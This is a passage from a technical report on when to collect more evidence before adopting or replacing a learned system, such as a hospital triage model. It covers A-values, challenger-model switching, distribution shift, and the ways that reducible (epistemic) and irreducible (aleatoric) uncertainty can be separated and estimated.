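All these methods control how often the hospital draws a false conclusion. None of them accounts for the cost of following another patient or the number of people the decision will affect. If following each patient became ten times as expensive, the boundaries of Wald's test would stay at ±2.944. The hospital might also use the test to distinguish between failure rates that lead to the same decision. If the nurses under-triage 5% of patients, the hospital may want the model whether its failure rate is 1% or 2%.

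The same problem arises in the comparison with the nurses. After 100 patients, the estimated benefit was one standard error above zero, which is not statistically significant for either the department with 100,000 future patients or the clinic with 5,000. But the EVSI justified following another 100 patients only for the department.

*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) notes that e-values don't determine whether more information is worth its cost. It proposes a statistic that does, the abstention value or A-value.

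### The A-value

The method starts with an estimate X₁ of a policy's benefit over current practice, with standard error s₁. The decision maker can adopt the policy, reject it, or collect more data. Collecting more data means running an independent follow-up study of the same benefit, at a fixed cost c and with standard error s₂. After the follow-up, the decision maker adopts the policy if the precision-weighted average of the two estimates is positive and rejects it otherwise.

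Epanomeritakis and Viviano compare rules by regret, which is the loss relative to someone who knew the true benefit and decided at once. Adopting a harmful policy causes regret equal to the harm, and rejecting a beneficial one causes regret equal to the benefit forgone. A follow-up study adds c to the regret in either case. The minimax-regret rule has the lowest expected regret in the worst case, over all possible true benefits. Minimising the worst loss instead would be no use, because the safest rule would be never to adopt anything.

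For someone who adopts the system whenever its estimated benefit is positive, expected regret is highest when the true benefit or harm is about 0.75 standard errors, where it reaches 0.17 standard errors. Expected regret is smaller when the true effect is tiny, because a wrong decision does little damage, and when it is very large, because the estimate will almost certainly have the right sign.

The best rule has a threshold τ. The decision maker adopts if X₁/s₁ is at least τ, rejects if it is −τ or less, and collects more data if it is in between. The threshold is the value of τ that minimises the largest value, over all d ≥ 0, of

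d × Φ(−τ − d) + d × ∫ Φ(−wx − d/w) φ(x − d) dx + (c/s₁) × [Φ(τ − d) − Φ(−τ − d)]

where d is the size of the true benefit in standard errors, w is s₂/s₁, and the integral runs from −τ to τ. The first term is the expected loss from a wrong immediate decision, the second is the loss from a wrong decision after the follow-up, and the third is the cost of the follow-up multiplied by the chance of needing it.

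| Cost of follow-up, as a multiple of s₁ | Threshold if the follow-up is as precise as the first study | Threshold if the follow-up is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.880 | 5.564 |
| 0.05 | 0.564 | 2.757 |
| 0.1 | 0.265 | 1.295 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.469 |

The usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96, is right only when a follow-up study costs a particular amount. That amount is 0.15% of the standard error if the follow-up is as precise as the first study, and about 7% if it is perfectly precise.

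The A-value is the break-even cost of a follow-up. Under the rule, the decision maker collects more data if the follow-up costs less than the A-value and otherwise decides now. Calculating the A-value requires only the estimate, its standard error and the precision of the follow-up. For a given standard error, the A-value rises as the evidence becomes less conclusive. For a given p-value, it is proportional to the standard error, because mistakes can be more costly when the standard error is larger.

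In the triage example, X₁ and s₁ are both 1, and the published figures imply an A-value of about 0.019 per future patient for another 100 patients. That is about 1,900 units for the department and 95 for the clinic. Since the follow-up costs 200 units, the department should collect more data and the clinic should decide now. The EVSI led to the same decisions but relied on a prior. The department needs an estimate about 1.9 standard errors from zero before it decides, and the clinic needs one about 0.67 standard errors from zero.

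### Cash transfers and aspirin

Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the method to 42 evaluations of unconditional cash transfers to poor households. They measured the benefit as the rise in monthly household consumption per $100 transferred. To convert A-values to money, they assumed a $10 million rollout that gives $1,000 to each of 10,000 households and raises consumption for a year. They also assumed that each follow-up would be as precise as the original study.

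The median break-even cost was about $3,500, but the mean was about $310,000. For most programmes, the existing evidence was strong enough that almost no follow-up would be worth its cost. Only three programmes, in Nepal, Kenya and Ghana, justified a follow-up costing $500,000. After a deduction for administrative costs, the median rose to about $15,700, but still only three programmes justified such a study.

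The ranking differs from one based on p-values. A programme in Kenya had a less conclusive result than one in Bangladesh, with a p-value of 0.38 compared with 0.28. But the Bangladeshi programme's standard error was ten times as large, and its break-even cost was $198,000, compared with $30,000 for the Kenyan programme.

Without a prior, the programme in Nepal had the highest break-even cost of all, $6.8 million. Its estimated effect was −3.9, with a standard error of 37.3. The worst case behind the $6.8 million is an effect of roughly $28 a month for every $100 transferred, which over a year would be more than three times the transfer. The researchers also estimated a prior from all 42 programmes, with a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 2. With that prior, another equally noisy study in Nepal was worth almost nothing, because it would hardly ever change the decision. Someone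 who considers the other programmes relevant will find the second answer more sensible.

In simulations based on the 42 programmes, choosing follow-ups by A-value generally did as well as or better than choosing them by p-value, standard error or the estimated prior. However, the simulations treated each programme's noisy estimate as its true effect. The simulated effects were therefore probably more spread out than the real ones, which puts the rule based on the estimated prior at a disadvantage.

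A second application used data from a trial of aspirin after stroke, divided into eight groups by age and sex. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on six-month survival included zero in every group, so none of the effects was statistically significant. Epanomeritakis and Viviano priced a follow-up trial of 1,000 patients at $42 million and assumed that the result would affect 10,000 patients a year in each group for ten years. The rule still recommended giving aspirin to three of the groups immediately, without waiting for a significant result, and running a further trial for the other five.

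### Applying the A-value to a learned system

The A-value leaves out the benefits lost while waiting for the follow-up, because those losses depend on the unknown true benefit and the method requires a cost that does not depend on it. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider this omission acceptable when the delay is short compared with the time the policy will be in use. In the triage example, the department's advantage from collecting more data is about 1,700 units. If the model's true benefit is 1 unit per patient, a delay of about six days, or 1,700 visits, would cancel that advantage.

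Several other conditions would have to hold. The first study must give an unbiased estimate of the system's benefit over current practice, with all harms in one unit. A silent trial that only counts errors doesn't provide that estimate. The system must stay the same during the follow-up and afterwards. Both studies must measure the benefit for the patients on whom the hospital will use the system.

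The estimate must also be roughly normally distributed, which is a problem when the main danger is a rare disaster. If a failure that kills several patients happens once in 10,000 visits, a study of 100 patients will almost certainly contain none. The estimated benefit will then be too high and the standard error too small, so the A-value will make the evidence look more conclusive than it is. An extension of the method allows harm to be given more weight than forgone benefit, but this doesn't help if the harm is missing from the data.

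### Switch, discard or continue

Many learned systems do change while data come in. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, study an organisation that already uses an incumbent model and gains a new source of data. The old training data lack the new features, so a challenger model that uses those features must learn from a small but growing dataset. At each decision point, the organisation can switch to the challenger, discard it for good, or keep collecting data.

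Unlike the A-value, this framework counts the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose n cases arrive in each of T periods, and G(t) is the challenger's expected advantage per case if its training ends at period t. Each case costs c for the new features, both before and after the switch, and switching costs cₛ once. The value of switching at t is then

n(T − t)G(t) − cₛ − cnT

Waiting raises G(t) but leaves fewer periods in which to benefit from it. Digalakis and colleagues assume that the advantage follows a common pattern for learning curves,

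G(t) = g* − g₀(nt)^(−α)

where g* is the challenger's eventual advantage, g₀ is its initial handicap, and α is the speed of learning. Over long horizons, the best time to switch grows in proportion to T^(1/(1+α)), so an organisation should wait longer if the challenger learns slowly. The costs don't depend on t, so they determine whether to switch but not when.

Suppose the triage model's challenger uses a new blood test and its advantage over the incumbent after t days is 1 − 5/√t, so it overtakes the incumbent after 25 days. If the hospital will use it until day 1,000, the best day to switch is about day 209. Switching is worthwhile only if the blood test costs less than about 0.52 units per patient. This calculation assumes that the challenger stops learning once it is in use. A hospital that could keep retraining it would have less reason to wait so long.

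In practice, nobody knows the learning curve in advance, so Digalakis and colleagues compared several procedures that estimate the challenger's advantage from held-out data. A one-shot procedure evaluates the challenger once, at a date set beforehand. A greedy procedure puts a confidence interval around the current value of switching and stops when the interval excludes zero. A look-ahead procedure also estimates how fast the challenger is improving, and continues if waiting would be worthwhile under an optimistic projection. One version of it adds a margin for statistical error, and the researchers proved that, under certain conditions, this version's average shortfall from the best possible result grows more slowly than the horizon.

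They tested the procedures on 705,302 loans from Lending Club, an online lender. The incumbent used seven features and learned from 189,250 loans. The challenger used 29 features and could be evaluated at eight points, the first after 500 loans and the last after 127,500. In one of the two main scenarios, which had a simple model with high training costs, the best time to switch was at about the fourth point. In the other, which had a more complex model with low training costs, it was at about the sixth.

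Over 30 simulated runs of each scenario, the look-ahead procedure with the error margin came close to the best possible value in both. The greedy procedure's results varied widely, partly because it sometimes discarded a good challenger after a few noisy evaluations. The one-shot procedure did well when its date happened to be right. Evaluating at the fourth point worked in the first scenario but not in the second, and buying only the first batch or all the data lost money in both. When the new data were expensive, the look-ahead procedure switched to the simple model slightly too late and made a loss, although a well-timed switch would have made a small profit.

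These results probably overstate how well the procedures work. The researchers chose the confidence settings based on performance in similar scenarios, and left out three useful features to widen the gap between the models. They also let the challenger learn from each loan's outcome in order of funding date, although borrowers had three or five years to repay, so a real lender would have had to wait much longer for the same data.

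### When deployment conditions differ from the sample

All these guarantees apply to the process that produced the data. BSI's industrial inspection standard, *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, assumes that faults occur randomly and independently, and gives a production process under statistical control as an example of where to use its plans. A hospital's patients are less uniform. Suppose the triage model fails on 0.5% of adults and 6% of children. A hospital that tests it only on adults will very probably accept it. If a quarter of its patients are children, the model's overall failure rate will be about 1.9%, close to the rate the test was meant to exclude.

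Digalakis and colleagues left out loans from 2018 to 2020, when applications to Lending Club fell sharply and default rates became unstable. Their results therefore give little evidence of how the procedures would perform when conditions change this much, which is when a lender might most need to know whether to replace its model.

Unlike Wald's test, e-values don't require every patient to have the same risk. The bet against a 2% failure rate remains valid as long as each patient's chance of failure is at least 2%, given everything that has happened before. But rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the chance was below 2% for some of the patients tested, not that it was for all of them or will be for the next one.

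The hospital can deal with known differences by drawing its test cases at random from the patients it will serve, or by testing children separately. To detect changes after deployment, it can keep betting. If it starts a new bet against a 1% failure rate just as the true rate rises to 2%, the e-value will take roughly 770 patients to reach 20. But if the bet has already run for 10,000 patients at a true rate of 1%, the e-value will typically have fallen close to zero, and detecting the change may take more than 8,000 further patients. The hospital therefore has to start new bets regularly, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

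## Theorems on which uncertainty more data can remove

How much uncertainty more data would remove depends on where the data would come from. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues include the data source in a general definition of reducible uncertainty, and Young proves what goes wrong when the source is left unspecified.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

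Bickford Smith and colleagues start from the decision rather than the model. They define uncertainty as the loss that a decision maker expects from the best available action, given what they now believe:

h(pₙ) = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

Here z is the unknown outcome, pₙ represents the decision maker's beliefs about z after n observations, and ℓ(a, z) is the loss from taking action a when the outcome is z.

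Variance and entropy are special cases of the lowest expected loss. If the task is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the best action is to name the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state a probability for each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, the lowest expected loss is the entropy. Two people who face different decisions may therefore need different measures of uncertainty.

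For the triage decision, uncertainty can be measured as the expected loss of the better action. Suppose missing a critical patient carries a loss of 19 and escalating needlessly carries a loss of 1. For a patient with risk p, the expected loss of the better action is the smaller of 19p and 1 − p. This measure correctly ranks the two cases described earlier, which epistemic uncertainty ranked in the wrong order. If two equally likely models put the risk at 0.1 and 0.9, the expected loss is 0.5 now and would still be 0.5 if the hospital learned which model was right, because it would escalate either way. If the models put the risk at 0.03 and 0.07, the expected loss is 0.95 now and would fall to 0.75. The reducible part is therefore 0 for the first patient, who has 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and 0.2 for the second, who has 0.006 bits.

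### Expected uncertainty reduction

New data change the hospital's beliefs and so its expected loss. The expected uncertainty reduction from m further observations is

EUR(π, m) = E[h(pₙ) − h(pₙ₊ₘ)]

where π is the policy for collecting data, and the average runs over the data that this policy might produce. A particular set of results can increase uncertainty, for example by contradicting what the hospital believed.

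To calculate a value from the formula, the hospital needs to specify a loss, a learning method that turns data into predictions, and a way of collecting data. Changing any of these can change the amount of reducible uncertainty, even if the model stays the same. When the learning method is exact Bayesian updating and the hospital averages over the data it expects to see, the formula gives the expected value of sample information (EVSI).

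As m grows without limit, the expected reduction approaches the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible. Bickford Smith and colleagues advise putting little weight on this limit, since nobody has infinite data. The hospital also doesn't know the process that will generate its future cases, so it has to simulate them with its current model, and it often has to approximate how the model would learn from them. The errors from the simulation and the approximation are both likely to grow with m. An estimate for the next 400 patients is more reliable than one for infinitely many, and it concerns a study that the hospital could run.

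The usual epistemic term is only a forecast of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and it can be badly wrong. For the coin whose bias could be anything, the epistemic part was 0.083 of a total variance of 0.25, but that 0.083 is an average over all the coins it might be. Endless tossing will remove none of the 0.25 if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin has two heads.

In the long run, the collection policy stops mattering in the special case where the model can represent the truth, the updating is exact, and the policy samples every kind of input densely. A hospital that sees only adults does not meet the last condition.

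### A question that the data cannot answer

In Young's main example, all the training data come from one of two regions, and the question concerns the other. In the hospital's terms, suppose every training case is an adult and the question is whether a child with a certain complaint is critically ill. There are two equally likely hypotheses, one that 90% of children with this complaint are critically ill and the other that 10% are. Under both hypotheses, half of the adults with this complaint are critically ill.

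The child's averaged risk is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the hospital knew which hypothesis was true, 0.469 bits would remain. This is the aleatoric part, and the other 0.531 bits are epistemic. Any set of adult results is equally probable under both hypotheses, so even after a million adults the hypotheses are still equally likely and the epistemic part is still 0.531 bits.

Data on children reduce the epistemic part quickly. It falls to 0.211 bits on average after one child with the complaint is observed, and to 0.018 after five. In the noiseless version of the example, all such children are critically ill under one hypothesis and none are under the other, so the whole bit is epistemic and observing a single child removes it.

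Young uses the noiseless version to prove that a common measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its common definition. Researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown hypothesis, and they define it as the part that more training data would remove. All of the child's uncertainty is epistemic under the measure, but none of it is under the definition, because adult cases never reduce it.

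More test data from the same source would not expose the gap either, because the model is right about adults and passes every check on them. A calibration check compares predicted risks with observed frequencies. On children, it would soon reveal the error, since the model predicts 50% and the true rate is 90% or 10%. Young's warning that a model in this position passes every calibration check therefore holds only for checks on adults.

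### The three-way split

Young's solution is to define reducibility relative to an acquisition class. For each class, one asks how low the expected epistemic term could go under the best plan in that class, with no limit on the number of observations. This divides the uncertainty into three parts:

- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the hospital knew which hypothesis was true. In the example it is 0.469 bits.
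- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty is what unlimited further cases from the same source would remove. In the example it is zero.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty is what the same source cannot remove but a wider acquisition class can. If the wider class includes children, it is 0.531 bits.

If the hospital has no way to study children, the 0.531 bits are neither aleatoric nor reducible by anything it can do. Which uncertainty is reducible depends on the hospital's options. If a children's hospital offers to share its records, the uncertainty about the child becomes reducible, although the offer itself doesn't change the amount of uncertainty.

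The source can also be wrong without leaving anyone out. Suppose the hospital uses its records to find out whether escalation saves lives. Escalation cuts the risk of death from 20% to 15% for patients who look unwell and from 4% to 3% for everyone else, and half of the patients look unwell. Nurses escalate 80% of those who look unwell and 10% of the others, but they don't record how a patient looks. In the records, the death rate will be about 14% among escalated patients and 7% among the rest. With more records, the hospital could estimate these rates more precisely, but it would never learn from them that escalation helps. If it escalated patients at random, it would find a death rate of 9% with escalation and 12% without.

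Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design*, first estimate the treatment's effect from the records, then use a small experiment to learn only the correction. They prove that this is faster than learning everything from the experiment if the correction varies more smoothly than the outcomes. When the aim is to decide whom to treat, their method chooses patients who will help to settle whether the treatment does good or harm, because, as they put it, "Pure epistemic uncertainty does not equate to utility." The method assumes that the treatment has the same effect in the records and the experiment, and that the experiment can reach every kind of patient who matters. They test it on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

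### When relevant cases are rare

Few sources contain no relevant cases at all. Young therefore also considers a source in which a small share η of the cases is relevant. Let ε be the noise in each label (10% in the example, since one child in ten goes against the true hypothesis) and let c be the original epistemic term. After K relevant cases, Young shows, at least (c/2) × [4ε(1 − ε)]ᴷ remains. Irrelevant cases contribute nothing, so one only has to average over the number of relevant cases among n:

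remaining epistemic term ≥ (c/2) × [1 − η(1 − 2ε)²]ⁿ

Because (1 − x)ⁿ is never less than 1 − nx, the bracket raised to the power n is at least one half whenever nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most one half. At least a quarter of c then remains. If ε is 0.1 and one case in 10,000 is relevant, this is true up to

n = 0.5 / (0.0001 × 0.64) ≈ 7,800

The bound is conservative. An exact calculation for this example shows that about 64% of the epistemic term remains after 7,800 cases, and that reducing it to a quarter takes nearly 26,000. Two children from a source that specialises in the complaint would reduce it slightly further.

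| Further cases | Epistemic part remaining, in bits |
|---|---|
| Any number of adults | 0.531 |
| 7,800 from a source with one relevant case in 10,000 | 0.338 |
| 26,000 from that source | 0.130 |
| 1 relevant child | 0.211 |
| 2 relevant children | 0.120 |
| 5 relevant children | 0.018 |

Whether 26,000 cases are too many to collect depends on how busy the hospital is. The department with 100,000 visits a year would collect them in about three months, while the clinic with 5,000 would need more than five years.

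The example also shows why the infinite limit is a poor guide. An endless supply of data will include enough relevant cases however rare they are, so the three-way split counts all 0.531 bits as sample-reducible. Young accepts that the contradiction between measure and definition is exact only when the source contains no relevant cases. For a hospital with a budget of 7,800 cases, a source with one relevant case in 10,000 is not much better than a source with none.

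### The value of one more observation

Young also derives an exact formula for how much one observation reduces the epistemic term. Let Y be the outcome that the hospital wants to predict, J the unknown hypothesis and Z the new observation. Given the data so far, the expected reduction is

I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The proof takes one step. The information that Y and Z together carry about J is the same whichever comes first, so

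I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z)

and moving two terms across the equals sign gives the result.

I(J; Z) is how much the observation reveals about the hypothesis. I(J; Z | Y) is how much it would still reveal to someone who already knew the outcome. The formula subtracts this amount because that information doesn't help predict the outcome. For the first child with the complaint, the difference is 0.531 − 0.211 = 0.320 bits. For an adult, both terms are zero.

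The result can be negative, in which case new data raise the epistemic term. Young gives an example with three bits, which can be pictured as a blood test. Half of the patients are ill, and the machine detects illness perfectly, but there is an even chance that it is wired to reverse every result. Before the test, knowing the wiring would not help to predict whether the patient is ill, so all of the 1 bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. After the test, knowing the wiring would reveal whether the patient is ill, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The total is still 1 bit, and the doctor can predict the illness no better or worse than before.

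A less artificial example uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. Young compares two hypotheses that agree between −3 and 3, where all the data lie, but differ in how widely the curve can vary outside that range. At 4, the epistemic term rose with each increase in the number of observations, from 0.0115 nats with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32. It stayed at 0.1155 nats at 8, which is too far from the data for them to have much influence.

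Young's conclusion that a system which responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data is spending money on something "worth at most zero" is correct in the two-region example but not in general. The theorem about free evidence implies that new data never raise total uncertainty on average. In the Gaussian-process example, observations near the edge of the range help to predict the curve just beyond it under either hypothesis. The aleatoric term therefore falls by more than the epistemic term rises, and the prediction at 4 improves. A hospital that tracked only the epistemic term would mistake useful data for harmful data.

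The rise occurs because Young counts only the choice between two hypotheses as epistemic, and counts everything else that data can reveal about the curve as aleatoric. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) instead defines epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss from not knowing all of the model's parameters, and proves that this quantity shrinks as data accumulate. But in the two-region example it stays level, because adult cases carry no information about the child.

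One can also count too much uncertainty as epistemic. Many settings of a neural network's weights produce identical predictions. For example, exchanging two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. No amount of data can determine which of these settings is right. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) analyses this kind of uncertainty, which persists even when the network's predictions are settled. A hospital that waited for it to disappear would never stop collecting data, even if it had nothing left to learn about its patients.

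### A test of whether more data helps

If a source cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, more data from it will never lower the epistemic term on average. A clear fall therefore proves that the source can distinguish them. Young turns this into a statistical test:

1. Simulate many small datasets from the source, calculate the epistemic term exactly for each, and take the average.
2. Do the same for larger datasets.
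3. If the average has fallen by more than a margin for simulation error, reject the hypothesis that the source is uninformative.

Young compared datasets of 2 and 24 observations, simulating 8,000 of each size. A margin of 0.021 nats kept the chance of a wrong rejection to at most 5%. One control used the two hypotheses that differ only outside the range of the data. The test rejected in none of ten runs, and the measured change was zero to five decimal places. The other control used hypotheses that also differ within the range, so they can be distinguished using the data. The average fell by about 0.036 nats, and the test rejected in all ten runs.

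A flat curve is not proof that more data won't help, because the term may be falling too slowly to notice. In the example with one relevant case in 10,000, going from 2 to 24 cases would lower the epistemic term by about 0.0005 nats, roughly a fortieth of Young's margin. The test would almost certainly not reject, although this source would eventually remove all of the epistemic uncertainty. A curve can also be flat because the hypotheses make the same prediction at that point, which leaves nothing to learn there. A rising curve is not proof either, because the term may fall later. For hypotheses that differ in how quickly the curve varies, Young found that the term rose until there were about 12 observations and then fell.

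The test also needs a complete list of hypotheses with their probabilities, which is available in simulations but usually not in hospitals. Without the list, the hospital would have to estimate the epistemic term from its model, and Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble is not a reliable estimate. A rejection would also not be a sufficient reason to keep collecting data. It would show that more data from the source reduce uncertainty, but the reduction might be too small to change any decision.

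### Reducing aleatoric uncertainty by measuring more

Aleatoric uncertainty can also fall if the hospital records something new about each patient. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, state the result for modalities, which are types of data such as images, laboratory results or text. If x is what the hospital already measures and x′ is the new modality, then

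H(y | x) − H(y | x, x′) = I(y; x′ | x)

The right-hand side is never negative, so on average a new measurement either leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged or lowers it by exactly the information it adds about the outcome.

Suppose the hospital knows that patients with a particular age, complaint and set of vital signs have a 10% risk. The uncertainty is 0.469 bits, all of it aleatoric, so data from more such patients would not reduce it. A blood test divides these patients into a fifth with a 42% risk and four fifths with a 2% risk, which lowers the average uncertainty to 0.309 bits. With the costs used earlier, the expected loss per patient falls from 0.90 to 0.42, mainly because the hospital no longer has to escalate everyone.

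The theorem holds only on average. In the fifth of cases with a positive test, uncertainty rises from 0.469 to 0.98 bits. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-square-foot flat listed at $10 million, which seems almost certain not to sell until one learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue.

Experiments by Hoarau and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They trained models to sort insects into ten classes, and a model using photographs and locations reached 59.0% accuracy with 20,000 training insects, whereas one using DNA sequences reached 84.5% with 1,000. They also trained a model to identify eight diseases from hospital records, starting with basic facts such as age, weight and blood pressure, then adding laboratory tests and then microbiological cultures. For four of these diseases, the table gives the percentage of affected patients whom the model identified.

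| Disease | Basic record | With laboratory tests | With cultures as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli infection | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| End-stage renal disease | 1% | 65% | 64% |
| Hypertension | 21% | 30% | 27% |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 77% | 66% | 67% |

The fall for hyperlipidaemia doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes the true probabilities are known, while a trained model has to learn what each new measurement means from a limited number of cases. The model with only the basic record may also have assigned too many patients to a common disease. Overall accuracy never exceeded about 50%, so these figures are better evidence about which measurements matter than about how well such a system would work.

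Hoarau and colleagues use the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to choose between more cases and more measurements. Their procedure first produces a set of possible classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one member, the procedure stops. If not, it requests more labelled cases when the epistemic uncertainty is at least as large as the aleatoric, and a new modality when the epistemic uncertainty is smaller.

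For the child in the two-region example, the epistemic part is 0.531 bits and the aleatoric part is 0.469, so the procedure would request more labelled cases. If the only unlabelled cases were adults, it would keep requesting them without learning anything. Hoarau and colleagues avoid this by assuming that cases similar to the new one are available. They also prove that the epistemic part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but only if the model's beliefs about the new case become more concentrated as data accumulate, which doesn't happen in Young's example.

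### Reducible in principle

One could defend the textbook definition by saying that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some kind of data. The uncertainty about the child is then no problem for the definition, because data on children would remove it.

Young replies that anyone who says this has conceded the point, since whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one allows. Young also argues that many systems depend on the literal definition, though few researchers would defend it. Some systems select inputs with high epistemic uncertainty for more sampling from the same source. Some researchers validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used method builds this shrinkage into its formula. Young's reply is strong against these practices but weaker against someone who uses "epistemic"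 only to describe a lack of knowledge and decides separately how to collect data.

The defence has another weakness. If any data count, new measurements do too, so the blood test makes part of the aleatoric uncertainty reducible in principle as well. To keep the two kinds apart, the defender has to allow new cases but not new measurements. Even that rule can be unclear. Heiss and colleagues point out that a hospital that measures patients repeatedly can treat either each patient or each measurement as one observation. The uncertainty that more frequent measurements would remove is aleatoric under the first choice and epistemic under the second.

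Some authors conclude that the noise floor, the uncertainty left when the model has learned all it can, reflects a chosen level of description rather than a fact about the world. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen took this view when they let the modeller decide what counts as reducible. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) applies it to chatbots. Uncertainty about the right answer may look irreducible given the conversation so far, but it becomes reducible once the chatbot has a useful question to ask. The choice of model also matters. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will leave some error however much data is collected. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because the straight line can't do better, while others count it as epistemic because a more flexible model could.

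The choice does no harm if decisions don't depend on it. The National Research Council's earthquake panel pointed out that the choice of model changes the median hazard but leaves the mean about the same. A safety rule based on the median therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice about how to describe earthquakes. The hospital can avoid this problem by comparing expected losses. The blood test is worth 0.48 units per patient before its cost, whether one says it reduces aleatoric uncertainty or reveals something the hospital didn't know.

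## Experiments on whether models can separate the two uncertainties

A rule that stops collecting data when epistemic uncertainty is low needs an estimate of that uncertainty. Researchers can't check the estimate on ordinary data because they don't know the true value. They get round this by simulating data from a known process, or by collecting enough labels for each case that the label frequencies approximate the true probabilities.

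A system can choose which case to label next as long as its uncertainty estimates rank the cases correctly. To decide when to stop, it has to compare the estimates with a threshold, so their values must also be accurate. If every estimate is a tenth of the true value, the system will still label cases in the right order, but it will stop far too early.

### Systematic error that looks like noise

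Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained neural networks on data from a curve that they had chosen themselves:

y = sin(1/[5(x + 0.16)³]) + noise, with noise variance x⁴

Below x = 0.4 the curve oscillates more than seven times and has almost no noise. Above 0.4 it is smooth but noisy. Only about 18% of the training cases fall in the difficult part.

The deep ensemble consisted of ten networks, each of which output a prediction and an estimate of the noise variance. In the difficult part, the networks missed the oscillations in much the same way. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was therefore high there, although the data had almost no noise, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low even though its predictions were badly wrong.

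This happens because training pushes the noise output towards the average squared distance between the outcomes and the network's own prediction. If f(x) is the true mean, f̂(x) the prediction and σ²(x) the true noise variance, the expected noise estimate is

σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

so the network's own error counts as noise.

Suppose the triage model also predicts how many hours it will be until a patient deteriorates. For one group of patients the true average is 10 hours, with a variance of 1, and two networks predict 5.9 and 6.1 hours. Their noise estimates will average about 17, and their disagreement gives an epistemic variance of 0.01. Only 1 of the 17 is noise, and the other 16 come from an error that both networks share.

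Given these estimates, the hospital would follow the simple rule by no longer collecting cases and perhaps adding a blood test, even though more cases might improve the networks. When Jiménez and colleagues increased the training data from 100 cases to 500, the deep ensemble's mean error fell from 0.147 to 0.100, and the average error in its estimate of the noise's standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.122. Some of the uncertainty attributed to noise could therefore be reduced with more data from the same source.

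Regularisation makes the problem worse. Regularisation techniques, such as ending training early, stop a network from fitting every fluctuation in its training data. Regularised networks are smoother and more alike, so their predictions differ less, while the error they share grows. A developer could bring the differences within an ensemble below a stopping threshold by regularising it more strongly, without collecting new data.

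### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty and argue that the common methods each miss some of them.

| Source | What it means | Does a deep ensemble's disagreement include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best model of the chosen type differs from the truth, like a straight line and a curved relationship | No |
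| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull the trained model away from the best of its type, in a consistent direction | No |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample of cases would have produced a different model | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another random starting point or order of cases would have produced a different model | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | The cases in use differ from the training cases | Only indirectly, if the networks disagree more on unfamiliar cases |

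More cases from the same source usually reduce estimation bias and data uncertainty. They don't remove approximation error, which calls for a more flexible model, or distributional uncertainty, which calls for cases from other sources. Of the five, a deep ensemble directly measures only procedural uncertainty, which the hospital could reduce without new data by averaging the predictions of more networks.

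Measuring data uncertainty requires training on fresh datasets. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from their curve, trained ten networks on each, and calculated how much the predictions varied across all 200 networks. They compared this actual variance with the epistemic estimates from several methods. A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on a random resample of the same data. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off random units each time it predicts. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation both approximate a Bayesian neural network.

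| | Variance with 100 cases | Variance with 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Actual variance across retrained networks | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

Suppose someone stops collecting data when the estimated epistemic variance falls below 0.01. With any of the first three methods, they would stop by 100 cases, when the actual variance is still four times the threshold. With either of the last two, they would still be collecting at 500 cases, with an estimate at least about 30 times too high. All five estimates fell as the data increased, so all five methods would have passed a check that the estimate shrinks with more data.

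Even the actual variance omits the error that the networks share. With 100 cases, the deep ensemble's mean error was 0.147, which implies a squared error of at least 0.022, about three times its total estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. That is reasonable for the ensembles in this experiment, but the Laplace estimate was about a hundred times the actual variance. They also argue that methods that fail on such a simple curve are unlikely to do better on complex data. They chose the curve because part of it is hard to learn, so failure on it doesn't establish their claim. But they found the same problems on a large real dataset, which they divided into 100 separate parts of 12,067 cases each to imitate fresh samples.

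### Ensembles that agree or disagree for the wrong reasons

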